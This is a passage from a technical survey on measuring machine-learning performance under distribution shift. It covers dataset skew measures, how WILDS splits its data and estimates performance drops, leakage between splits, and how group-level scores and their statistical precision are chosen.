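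To measure the skew, Yang and colleagues use entropy. The entropy of a variable, $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$, is zero if only one value occurs and largest if all values are equally common. Dividing by the largest possible value gives the normalized entropy, which is 1 for perfectly balanced data:

$$H_{\text{norm}}(Y) = \frac{H(Y)}{\log k},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. The same formula works for attributes. For spurious correlations, they use the mutual information $I(A;Y) = H(A) + H(Y) - H(A,Y)$, which measures how much knowing the attribute tells about the class. They normalize it so that 1 means a perfect link:

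$$I_{\text{norm}}(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}.$$

In the Waterbirds training set, for example, about 73.0% of the images show landbirds on land, 3.8% landbirds on water, 1.2% waterbirds on land and 22.0% waterbirds on water. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.782 for the type of bird, 0.825 for the background and 1.068 for the four combinations. The mutual information is $0.782 + 0.825 - 1.068 = 0.539$, and its normalized value is $2 \times 0.539 / 1.607 = 0.67$. Bird type and background each have two values, so their entropies are divided by $\log_2 2 = 1$, which gives normalized entropies of 0.78 and 0.82.

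| Dataset | Attribute | Link between attribute and class | Balance of attribute | Balance of class | Types assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Spurious correlation, both imbalances |
| CelebA | Gender | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Attribute imbalance |
| CivilComments | Identity mentioned | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | Both imbalances |
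| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Race and gender | Below 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | Both imbalances |
| NICO++ (photos) | Context | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Both imbalances, attribute generalization |

For attribute generalization there is no scale, only a check for whether any test group is missing from the training data.

Waterbirds is an extreme case. The spurious correlation in CelebA, another standard benchmark dataset, is only a sixth as strong by this measure. Results on Waterbirds alone are therefore weak evidence about datasets with milder correlations.

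A low value doesn't rule out a harmful shortcut, though. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs. Even if all of those pairs were contradictions, the normalized mutual information would be only about 0.12. The measure is an average over the whole dataset, so a strong clue that appears in few examples has little effect on it, just as a small group has little effect on average accuracy. This may help explain why MultiNLI and CivilComments don't count as spurious correlations here, although other researchers chose both datasets to study that problem.

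The assigned types also don't follow a fixed cut-off, so the measured values are more informative. NICO++ is listed as class-imbalanced with a balance of 0.98, while MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, is not, with a balance of 0.97.

### What other suites add

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. This update, WILDS 2.0, keeps the labelled data and scoring unchanged, so results remain comparable. The new examples come from the training domains, the validation or test domains, or additional ones, depending on what people in the field could realistically collect. For example, hospitals accumulate unlabelled slides in their normal work, and iWildCam gained photos from 3,215 more cameras. WILDS 2.0 leaves out code completion because the next token always serves as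 the label, and RxRx1 because unlabelled images for that task aren't typically available. So far, the extra data has produced clear gains on only two datasets.

BREEDS reorganizes ImageNet using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings, to group narrow categories into broader classes. Models train on some subcategories of a class and are tested on others. A class of dogs, for example, might contain different breeds in training and testing. This method can vary the shift without collecting new photos, but few real applications would exclude whole subcategories in this way.

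NICO++ labels photos by both object and context. Yang and colleagues use a version with 60 kinds of object and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. They removed from the training set every combination with fewer than 75 images, to test whether a model can recognize a familiar object in a context where it has never seen that object. To fill gaps in coverage, Wild-Time focuses on changes over time, and TableShift covers tabular data, such as health and financial records, which WILDS lacks.

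*ODP-Bench* is broad because it combines existing datasets, but it also inherits their groups. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, its test set is the subgroup on which models did worst in earlier studies. A newer model may do worst on a different subgroup, which this test set would miss.

Two suites from 2026 extend the approach to other kinds of data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* covers models that combine several kinds of input. Its shifts are environmental, visual, cultural and, for machines, operational. In one dataset, a model has to diagnose faults in motors running at speeds absent from its training data.

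*ControlledShifts* (2026) deals with trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where moving agents such as cars will go, but its method could also be used for other tasks. One function, $c$, describes each scene by a characteristic such as crowdedness, and a second, $f$, uses that description to assign the scene to training or testing. For example, $f$ could hold out the most crowded scenes for testing. Researchers can add a new shift by choosing a new pair of functions, without collecting new data.

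All scenes in such a benchmark come from the same source in the same format, so format and data quality stay constant. The paper describes the induced shift as the only variation, but crowded scenes probably also differ in speed and road layout, and may be harder for any model, so withholding them changes all of these together.

### Convenient or important groups

Benchmark designers arguably test the groups they happen to have labels for, when other groups matter more. There is a good deal of evidence for this in WILDS. Camera, hospital, reviewer and repository IDs come with the data, while reliable information about people's race, health or income is scarce and often private. WILDS has no speech recognition dataset, although differences in how well speech recognition works for Black and white speakers are well documented. Koh and colleagues point out that the best-known audits tested commercial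 systems whose training data isn't public, that privacy laws often prevent the sharing of medical records, and that COMPAS, a widely used dataset on reoffending, has only a few thousand rows.

Convenience also affected the datasets that WILDS includes. The Amazon benchmark excludes people who write few reviews, so it can't show whether a model serves occasional reviewers worse than prolific ones. Its task is also partly a stand-in for a real application because, as Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge in the WILDS 2.0 paper, Amazon always has the star rating and nobody needs a model to predict it. In RxRx1, models do worse on a rare cell type, but the official score averages over all experiments because that type had too little training data to make the problem tractable.

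The objection is much weaker for other datasets. A hospital that buys a tumour detector needs to know whether it works on that hospital's slides, and an ecologist who installs a new camera needs to know whether the species classifier works there. In both cases, the recorded domain, a hospital or a camera, matches the unit in which people would use the model. The identity groups in CivilComments are coarse, but they are important as well as available. For Py150, WILDS scores only the names of classes and methods, which programmers most often want completed, even though it would have been easier to keep the previous version of the task, which counted every token, including punctuation.

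Requiring a performance drop creates a less obvious bias. The New York police stop data had some of the largest racial gaps that Koh and colleagues found. When they set their model's threshold to identify 60% of all weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians barely changed the figure for that group, which was then 13.1%. The team concluded that a distribution shift wasn't causing the gap and kept the data out of WILDS.

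Excluding a performance gap that a shift did not cause was sensible for a benchmark meant to compare training methods, since no method for handling shifts was likely to close it. An auditor who used the same criterion would discard one of the most serious findings. People whom a model wrongly flags suffer the same harm whether or not better training could have prevented it, so an audit has to start from the groups that errors could hurt and include them even if a shift did not cause the gap.

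## Splitting the data and measuring the drop

After choosing the domains, researchers decide which to use for training and which to keep for testing. They then subtract the OOD score from an ID score to measure how much the shift lowered performance. The ID score can come from several experiments, and on some datasets the choice of experiment halves the measured drop.

### A harder test or a harmful shift

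In the WILDS dataset GlobalWheat, a model must draw a box around every wheat head (the part of the plant that holds the grain) in a photo of a field. Koh and colleagues trained a detector on photos from five European countries. It scored 77.1% on new photos from the same sessions and 51.2% on photos from Australia and North America.

The other continents have different wheat varieties, light and growing conditions, which may have caused the model's errors. But wheat also grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are hard for any model to tell apart. If the test fields are harder, even a model trained on them would score lower there.

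Suppose a detector scores 80% in sparse fields and 50% in dense ones. If 20% of the training region's photos and 70% of the test region's photos show dense fields, its score falls from 74% to 59%, although it does as well as before on each kind of field. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a general formula for splitting up such a change. Let $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ be the shares of input $x$ in the old and new domains, and let $r_0(x)$ and $r_1(x)$ be the model's average loss on that input in each. The average loss then rises by

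$$\underbrace{\sum_x \big(p_1(x) - p_0(x)\big)\, r_0(x)}_{\text{different mix of inputs}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p_1(x)\,\big(r_1(x) - r_0(x)\big)}_{\text{different answers for the same inputs}}.$$

In the invented example, the whole drop comes from the first term. The shift may still not have done harm, because the formula describes only a single fixed model. The detector may score 50% in dense fields because no model could do better, or because it was trained on too few of them. To find out which, researchers have to train a second model on data from the test domain.

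Write $S(A \to B)$ for the score of a model trained on data from $A$ and tested on new data from $B$. The usual gap then has two parts:

$$S(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - S(\text{train} \to \text{test}) = \underbrace{S(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - S(\text{test} \to \text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{S(\text{test} \to \text{test}) - S(\text{train} \to \text{test})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}.$$

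For wheat, Koh and colleagues estimated how much of the drop came from harder photos. They replaced some of the European training photos with half of the photos from each test session and trained a new model. On the remaining test photos, the new model scored 63.3% and the original scored 49.6%. That gap is 13.7 points, compared with 25.9 in the original comparison, so about half of the apparent drop seems to come from harder photos.

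The effect of the shift varied between sessions. In one US session with strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves, the model scored only 48.9% even after training on photos from that session, and 17.9% without them. In the Canadian session, the two scores were 78.3% and 77.1%, so the shift barely lowered the score.

### Five in-distribution comparisons

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get an ID score:

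| Comparison | Model trains on | ID score comes from | Same test data as the OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | Yes |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | Yes |
| Train-to-train | Training domains | Training domains | No |
| Average | All groups | All groups together | No |
| Random split | All domains, shuffled | All domains, shuffled | No |

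The test-to-test comparison isolates the shift best, but it needs a labelled training set from the test domains as large as the original one. None of the WILDS datasets has that much data. The team could run it on ENCODE, a candidate they later rejected, in which a model predicts where a protein binds to DNA in different types of cell. Each cell type comes with labels for a large part of the genome. For a protein called MAX, they held out one cell type at a time and scored the models by average precision, where higher is better. Two of the results were:

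| Held-out cell type | ID, train-to-train | ID, test-to-test | OOD | Train-to-train gap | Test-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM12878 | 69.2 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 22.9 | 2.9 |
| K562 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 63.6 | −4.4 | 12.3 |

The train-to-train gap is a misleading measure of the shifts to GM12878 and K562 because it also reflects how hard each cell type is. GM12878 is hard, and even a model trained on it does hardly better, so the shift causes little of the large gap. K562 is easy, so the gap makes the shift look harmless even though it causes a loss of 12 points.

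The test-to-test comparison underestimates the harm from a shift when the model trained on the test domain has too little data, because that model then scores lower than it should.

The mixed-to-test comparison, which the team used for wheat, is a version that needs less data from the test domains. It replaces part of the training set with test-domain data and keeps the total size about the same. It also checks that one model can handle both kinds of data. It can understate the ID score, because the model also has to fit the training domains or because researchers can spare only a little test data. In Camelyon17, the team moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Because the team added so little test data, the full drop from the shift is probably larger than these 12 points. The estimate is also rough, since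 accuracy varied a lot between training runs.

Train-to-train is so common because it needs no extra training and no labelled examples beyond the usual ones. It is reasonable when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random, as with the cameras in iWildCam and the code repositories in Py150. Even then, the training and test domains are equally hard only on average. The same iWildCam models classified 62.7% of photos correctly from the 32 validation cameras and 71.6% from the 48 test cameras, partly because the validation cameras took fewer photos with no animal in them.

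For subpopulation shift, the average comparison uses the overall score as the ID score and a low-scoring group's score as the OOD score. It suits datasets with many small groups, which may not have enough data to train a good model on each group alone. In CivilComments, for example, less than 4% of the training comments mention a Black identity, too few to train a good model on them alone. A gap between the two scores can also arise by chance or because people disagree more about which comments in a group are toxic. On Amazon, the score for the reviewer at the 10th percentile is 18.1 points below the average, and chance alone would produce a difference of 6.5 points.

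In a random split, researchers shuffle all the data and ignore the domains. WILDS uses this split for OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset of molecules, because each test scaffold contains only one molecule and can't be divided between training and testing. Even after shuffling, many test molecules share no scaffold with any training molecule, so the measured ID score and the gap are probably both too low.

### The drops in WILDS

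These are the results for standard training (ERM), with the comparison behind each ID score:

| Dataset | Score | Comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 (average over species) | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
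| GlobalWheat | Accuracy, averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
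| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

Koh and colleagues published these baselines in 2021, and newer models have raised some of the scores. The gaps also can't be ranked against one another, because the scores and comparisons differ. For five datasets, the team's results allow both of the main comparisons:

| Dataset | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
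|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| FMoW | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The train-to-train comparison gives the larger gap for the first three datasets and the smaller one for the other two. In RxRx1, the train-to-train test images include more of a rare cell type that the models do badly on, which lowers the ID score.

Changing the comparison can therefore look like progress or decline. WILDS 2.0 (Sagawa et al.) uses train-to-train for FMoW and PovertyMap, so its gaps on these datasets can't be compared with those in the first table.

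The Amazon test reviewers are new to the model, but most of the 18.1-point gap comes from differences between reviewers that exist whether or not they appeared in training. Accuracy at the 10th percentile was 57.3% for reviewers seen in training and 53.8% for new ones.

Koh and colleagues also chose their training settings by performance on OOD validation data, which makes the ID scores slightly lower than they could be. The effect is largest for Camelyon17, where choosing settings on ID data raised ID accuracy from 93.2% to 98.7%.

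### When two shifts combine

FMoW's low score for Africa appears only on images from later years, and it is much lower than the combined separate effects of year and region would explain. The average score fell 6.7 points on later images, and on images from the training years the worst region was just 1.4 points below the average. If these two effects added up, the worst region would have scored about 51.6% on later images. Instead, the worst region, Africa, scored 32.3%, 20.7 points below the average for those images.

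Accuracy for Africa fell by 36.8 points, more than the train-to-train gap of 26.0 points. The gap is smaller because it compares the worst region in each period, and in the earlier period that was usually Europe.

When the team replaced half of the training set with later images, the worst region was 8.8 points below the average on the later test images. So more than half of the regional gap depended on training only on old images. The cause of the change in Africa is less clear. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and land use there may have changed more than elsewhere. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually over the years, with no sharp fall that year. Oceania also had few training images, but its scores fell much less.

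PovertyMap, in which a model estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images, has a milder version of the same effect. Testing the model on new countries lowered the overall correlation between predicted and actual wealth by 0.04, from 0.82 to 0.78. In the group where the model did worse, urban or rural, the correlation fell by 0.12, from 0.57 to 0.45.

Shifts don't always compound. On the Amazon dataset, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 17.4 points below the average among familiar reviewers and 18.1 points below it among new ones. It is hard to predict which pattern a dataset will follow, so a test should combine the shifts that will occur together in use.

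### The datasets that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues tested several other shifts and left them out of the benchmark:

| Candidate | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ENCODE | New cell types | Large drops for some cell types, but unreliable training |
| BDD100K (driving photos) | New York to California | Drop of 1 point |
| BDD100K | Mixed times of day to non-daytime only | No drop |
| Amazon | New product categories | Clear drops in a few categories, small or none in most |
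| Amazon | Later years | Drop of at most 1.1 points |
| Yelp | Later years | Drop of at most about 3 points |
| Yelp | New reviewers | No drop at the 10th percentile |

They also left out the New York police stop data, where a shift did not explain the racial gaps.

The problem with ENCODE was that one model could not do well on all the cell types, even without a shift. For a second protein, JUND, models each trained on a single cell type averaged 62.4 on new data from that cell type, while models trained on several cell types averaged only 54.1 on new data from the same mixture. In one of the MAX experiments, training runs that did better on the validation cell type tended to do worse on the test cell type, which would have made it very hard to choose between methods.

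The size of the drop also depends on the comparison, as in the Amazon categories. A model trained on reviews of books, films and TV, home goods and electronics scored 75.4% on new reviews in those categories and 75.2% on clothing, a drop of only 0.2 points. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing, so the drop relative to that model was about 8 points. For some other categories, there were too few reviews to train a comparable model, so the team could not rule out a real drop.

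The BDD100K results come from train-to-train comparisons and have the same weakness. *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, a conference presentation of WILDS by David, Kundaje and colleagues, attributes the lack of a day-to-night drop to a sufficiently diverse training set. This is plausible because about half of the training photos were not taken in daylight.

WILDS only includes datasets with a large drop in performance, so it can't show how common such drops are. Counting the rejected candidates would help a little, but they aren't a random sample either, because the team looked for them in fields where specialists already struggled with shifts. To estimate how common large drops are, researchers would need to list the shifts before seeing any scores and publish every result.

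The selection also applies to how a single dataset is split. WILDS includes Amazon reviews split by reviewer because accuracy differs between reviewers, but the same reviews split by year would not have qualified. The benchmark is therefore not evidence that models of product reviews are fragile in general.

Selection can exaggerate the size of drops too. A gap that looks large by luck is more likely to pass the filter than one that looks small by luck. For most WILDS datasets this matters little, because scores vary by only a few points between training runs and the gaps are larger. The choice of test domain matters more. If Camelyon17's validation hospital had been its test hospital, the gap would have been about 8 points instead of 23. (That figure is somewhat flattering, since the team used the validation hospital to decide when to stop training.)

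### Leakage between splits

All of these comparisons require test examples that are new to the model. Leakage occurs when the training set contains copies of test examples or other closely related examples. Leakage from the ID test set inflates the ID score and makes the shift look more harmful than it is, while leakage from the OOD test set hides part of the drop.

An animal passing a wildlife camera sets off a burst of nearly identical photos, so shuffling single photos can put parts of the same burst in both the training and test sets. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021) reports that until shortly before its publication, all studies of species classification kept bursts together but let photos from the same camera appear in both sets. Scores were much worse when researchers split by camera, and worse still by ecosystem. iWildCam keeps each burst in one split, and its in-distribution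 test photos come from different days than the training photos.

How much leakage there is varies enormously:

- *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) put the overlap between ImageNet's training and test images at under 2% on both of its measures.
- *Datamodels* (2022) asked people to check suspicious pairs of images in CIFAR, a set of small photos. For roughly 10% of the test images, most reviewers agreed that there was leakage.
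- *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found 93% of the test images of the AICrowd Mapping Challenge in its training set. Several published methods had severely overfitted to this dataset.

The WILDS datasets have milder versions of the problem. Camelyon17's ID patches come from the same 30 slides as its training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap. Some of the 22.9-point gap may therefore come from training on the same slides, not just the same hospitals. In RxRx1's mixed-to-test comparison, the training set includes an image from the same well of cells as each test image, which probably helps the model. Camelyon17's mixed-to-test comparison avoids this by moving a whole slide into the training set.

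In PovertyMap, images of nearby villages can show some of the same ground. The original dataset kept such images in the same split, but WILDS assigns them at random within the training countries. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that memorization can raise the ID score, but they argue that memorizing places becomes a legitimate strategy as more of a country is labeled. A random split is reasonable for predicting accuracy within a well-surveyed country, but it makes the drop between countries look larger. Koh and colleagues measured a much larger drop than the original study did, and they attribute this to the different split.

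The usual remedy is to keep each group, such as a burst, slide or patient, within a single split. When the group labels are incomplete, researchers can search for similar images. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) did this for UK wildlife photos by measuring the cosine similarity between a neural network's numerical summaries of the images, with a threshold of 0.92. It also compared short codes computed from each image's brightness pattern. Dark and overexposed photos often have almost the same code even when they show different things, so a code match counted only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.80.

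Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured leakage in frames from drone videos by finding the most similar training image for each validation image. They counted pairs with a similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates. Their splitting method, which keeps similar images on the same side, removed 98.5% of the leakage they measured in a random split. But it also makes the two sides less alike, so a lower score can come from the missing duplicates, a new distribution shift or both.

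Another check is whether test examples close to the training data score better than the rest. *Fields of The World* (2024), a dataset for drawing field boundaries on satellite images, assigned blocks of three by three image patches to each split, so some test patches touch training patches. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the other test patches in any country. This is reassuring, but the check can't detect leakage that reaches further than one patch, because even the middle patch of a block is only one patch away from the neighbouring blocks.

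Leakage can also happen during pretraining. The model that Koh and colleagues used for Py150 had been pretrained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code that overlaps with the benchmark. They put every repository from CodeSearchNet into the training set so that none appeared in the validation or test data.

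## Choosing the score and testing enough examples

Testing a model on each group gives researchers one accuracy per group, but they usually want to rank models by a single number. How they combine the group accuracies can change which model ranks first. It also affects how much test data they need, because the lowest accuracy among many small groups depends heavily on luck.

### Six scores for the same predictions

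Suppose two models sort a test set of 1,000 photos from five wildlife cameras into deer and foxes. The set has 900 photos of deer and 100 of foxes.

| Camera | Deer + fox photos | Model A: correct deer + foxes | Model A: accuracy | Model B: correct deer + foxes | Model B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 + 20 | 376 + 8 | 96% | 352 + 16 | 92% |
| 2 | 280 + 20 | 275 + 7 | 94% | 255 + 15 | 90% |
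| 3 | 135 + 15 | 130 + 5 | 90% | 120 + 12 | 88% |
| 4 | 80 + 20 | 76 + 4 | 80% | 66 + 16 | 82% |
| 5 | 25 + 25 | 23 + 7 | 60% | 18 + 20 | 76% |

Six common ways to summarize these results are:

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Correct photos divided by all photos | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Adjusted accuracy | Mean of the five cameras' accuracies | 84.0% | 85.6% |
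| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest of the five | 60% | 76% |
| 25th percentile over cameras | Second lowest of the five | 80% | 82% |
| Macro F1 | Mean of the F1 scores for deer and foxes | 68.1% | 76.3% |
| Best-worst gap | Highest minus lowest | 36 points | 16 points |

Adjusted accuracy gives every group the same weight, so it equals the accuracy on a test set with equally many examples from each group. If $a_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$ and $G$ is the number of groups, then

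$$\text{adjusted accuracy} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g.$$

Macro F1 averages over the classes, here deer and foxes, instead of the cameras. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's examples that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

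Model A labels 51 photos as foxes and is right about 31 of them, so its precision for foxes is 61%. It finds 31 of the 100 foxes, so its recall is 31% and its F1 is 41%. Its F1 for deer is 95%, and the mean of the two F1 scores is 68%.

Model A has the higher average because it does better at the three busiest cameras. Model B is ahead on the other five scores.

Adjusted accuracy can still hide poor performance on one group when the model does well on the others. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for tabular data, on simulated data with four groups. Two of the groups made up 90% of the training data, but all four were equally common in the test data. Over 50 runs, adjusted accuracy averaged about 66% and worst-group accuracy about 31%, so the other three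 groups must have averaged about 78%.

Worst-group accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it ignores every group except the lowest-scoring one. A model that scored 76% at all five cameras would tie with model B, although B does better at four of them. A group with many wrong labels may also lower every model's score.

The minimum is also awkward to optimize mathematically, because its slope can jump when a different group becomes the worst. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* therefore uses adjusted accuracy to choose which groups to collect more data from, then checks the results with both scores.

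### The scores in WILDS

Koh and colleagues chose a score for each dataset to suit its application. Camelyon17 uses average accuracy, which is easy to interpret there because half the patches show tumour. GlobalWheat gives each photo session equal weight, so that sessions with many photos don't dominate the score. CivilComments and FMoW use accuracy on the worst group, because the goal is for the model to work for every identity and region.

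The Amazon dataset uses the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers because the goal is to be consistently accurate for all of them. Nine out of ten reviewers get at least that accuracy, but the score doesn't show how badly the model does for the remaining tenth.

iWildCam uses macro F1 because endangered species are rare by definition and are often the most important ones to monitor. About a third of the photos contain no animal. A model that labelled every photo "empty" would be right about a third of the time, but its macro F1 over the 182 classes would be close to zero.

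The two scores also rank real models differently. On photos from new cameras, standard training (ERM) reached a macro F1 of 31.0 and an average accuracy of 71.6%. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group, had a lower macro F1 of 23.9 but a slightly higher average accuracy of 72.7%. The 7-point difference in macro F1 is larger than the usual variation between training runs, while the 1.1-point difference in accuracy is smaller.

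Macro F1 gives a species with a handful of test photos as much weight as one with thousands, so a few lucky guesses can move the score. It also includes only species that occur in the test set, which makes scores from test sets with different species hard to compare.

PovertyMap uses the Pearson correlation to measure how well predicted wealth tracks actual wealth. The correlation is 1 if the predicted and actual values lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The official score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

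The benchmark splits urban from rural places because urban places are much richer on average. Suppose half the places are urban, and the urban average is two standard deviations above the rural one, using the standard deviation within each half. A model that recognized only whether a place was urban would have an overall correlation of 0.71, but it couldn't tell a poor village from a less poor one. The real models had an overall correlation of 0.78 in new countries, but only 0.45 on the official score.

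### When a smaller gap is no improvement

A developer can shrink the best-worst gap by making the model worse for the groups it serves well. In the camera example, a third model that scored 65% at four cameras and 60% at camera 5 would have a gap of 5 points. It would be worse than model A at four cameras and no better at the fifth.

Something similar happened on FMoW. Koh and colleagues compared standard training with CORAL, a method that encourages a network to represent different domains similarly. These are the accuracies on the later satellite images:

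| | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe | Oceania | Best-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.3% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 59.1% | 26.8 points |
| CORAL | 31.7% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 52.6% | 56.0% | 24.3 points |

CORAL had the smaller gap, but its accuracy was lower in all five regions. The accuracy difference in Africa is well within the variation between runs, but there is no sign that any region benefited from the smaller gap.

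Reports of a gap should therefore include the group accuracies. The same applies to other measures of evenness, such as HARMONY for language model benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem, since lowering accuracy on the better groups can't raise it.

### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and compared their worst-group accuracy with other scores. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher adjusted accuracy. They also tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. The table shows what happened when the team replaced ERM with group DRO:

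| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-case precision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6% → 89.0% | 86.9% → 92.6% | 76.4% → 61.5% | 95.1% → 91.4% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% → 70.6% | 77.7% → 78.5% | 57.8% → 49.6% | 85.4% → 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% → 76.0% | 79.7% → 80.8% | 76.0% → 74.7% | 80.9% → 81.1% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% → 78.6% | 83.1% → 88.5% | 60.7% → 70.9% | 84.1% → 88.8% |

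These are best-case figures, because the team picked each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself.

Precision can fall because of how the groups are defined. In these datasets, all examples in a group have the same correct answer, as in the group of blond men. Accuracy in that group is a form of recall, the share of blond men the model labels blond. It doesn't count dark-haired people mislabeled as blond, because those errors belong to other groups. A model that labels people blond more readily will do better on blond men but mislabel more people who aren't blond.

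The CelebA results imply that about 133 of every 1,000 test portraits show blond people. The ERM model found roughly 121 of them and wrongly labelled about 37 other people as blond. Group DRO found about 128 but wrongly labelled about 81. Blond men made up only 0.9% of the training portraits. If they are equally rare in the test set, the large rise in worst-group accuracy means Group DRO recognized two or three more blond men per 1,000 portraits.

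Each false label has little effect on worst-group accuracy because the other groups are large. The 44 additional errors are spread over 867 people, so accuracy on non-blond people falls only from about 96% to 91%. The same errors have a large effect on precision because the model labels few people blond.

On Waterbirds, precision rose by 10 points along with worst-group accuracy, an exception to the trade-off that Yang and colleagues call fundamental. A model that stops relying on the background misses fewer waterbirds on land and mislabels fewer landbirds on water.

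The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) helps to distinguish the two cases. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for predicting "blond". With group DRO, AUROC fell from 98.4% to 98.1% on CelebA and from 90.0% to 88.8% on CivilComments, but rose from 91.0% to 95.5% on Waterbirds. This suggests that on the first two datasets the method mostly changed how readily the model predicts the rarer class, while on Waterbirds it made the model better at telling the classes apart. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an AUROC for the whole test set can miss improvements in a tiny group.

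Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the model is used. Many false alarms may be acceptable if a positive result from an X-ray model leads to a second look by a doctor, but they may not be if it leads directly to an invasive procedure.

### How precise is a group's accuracy?

A test set is a sample, so a group's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance. If a model has true accuracy $a$ on a group and the test set contains $n$ independent examples from it, the typical size of this difference is the binomial standard error:

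$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 6.5 points with 50 examples and 1.4 points with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 57% to 83% with 50 examples and from 67% to 73% with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

The formula fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the estimated standard error is then zero. For example, a service with a true error rate of 10% would have about a 6% chance of making no errors on the roughly 27 portraits of lighter-skinned South African women in the Gender Shades audit. Exact binomial intervals remain valid in these cases.

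Comparing groups takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 75% accuracy, an evaluator needs about 1,100 examples from each group. Comparing two models on the same examples takes less data, because the examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions. The first gets 10 right that the second misses, and the second gets 20 right that the first misses. Their accuracies differ by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. If both models are about 80% accurate, testing each on a separate set of 200 questions would give a standard error of about 4 points.

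All of this assumes independent examples. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed the speech recognition data that Koenecke and colleagues had collected. The 4,282 matched clips came from only 105 speakers, and a service that misunderstands one clip from a speaker is likely to misunderstand others. If each speaker supplies $m$ clips and the errors on two clips from the same speaker have correlation $\rho$, the clips contain about as much information as

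$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 41 clips per speaker and an assumed correlation of 0.2, 4,282 clips are worth about 480.

Ignoring this can change a study's conclusions. When Herlihy and colleagues treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interact, meaning that their separate effects don't add up to the error rates for the four combinations. That evidence disappeared when they first averaged the clips for each speaker, but the separate effects of race and gender remained clear for all five services.

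### Why the lowest score is usually too low

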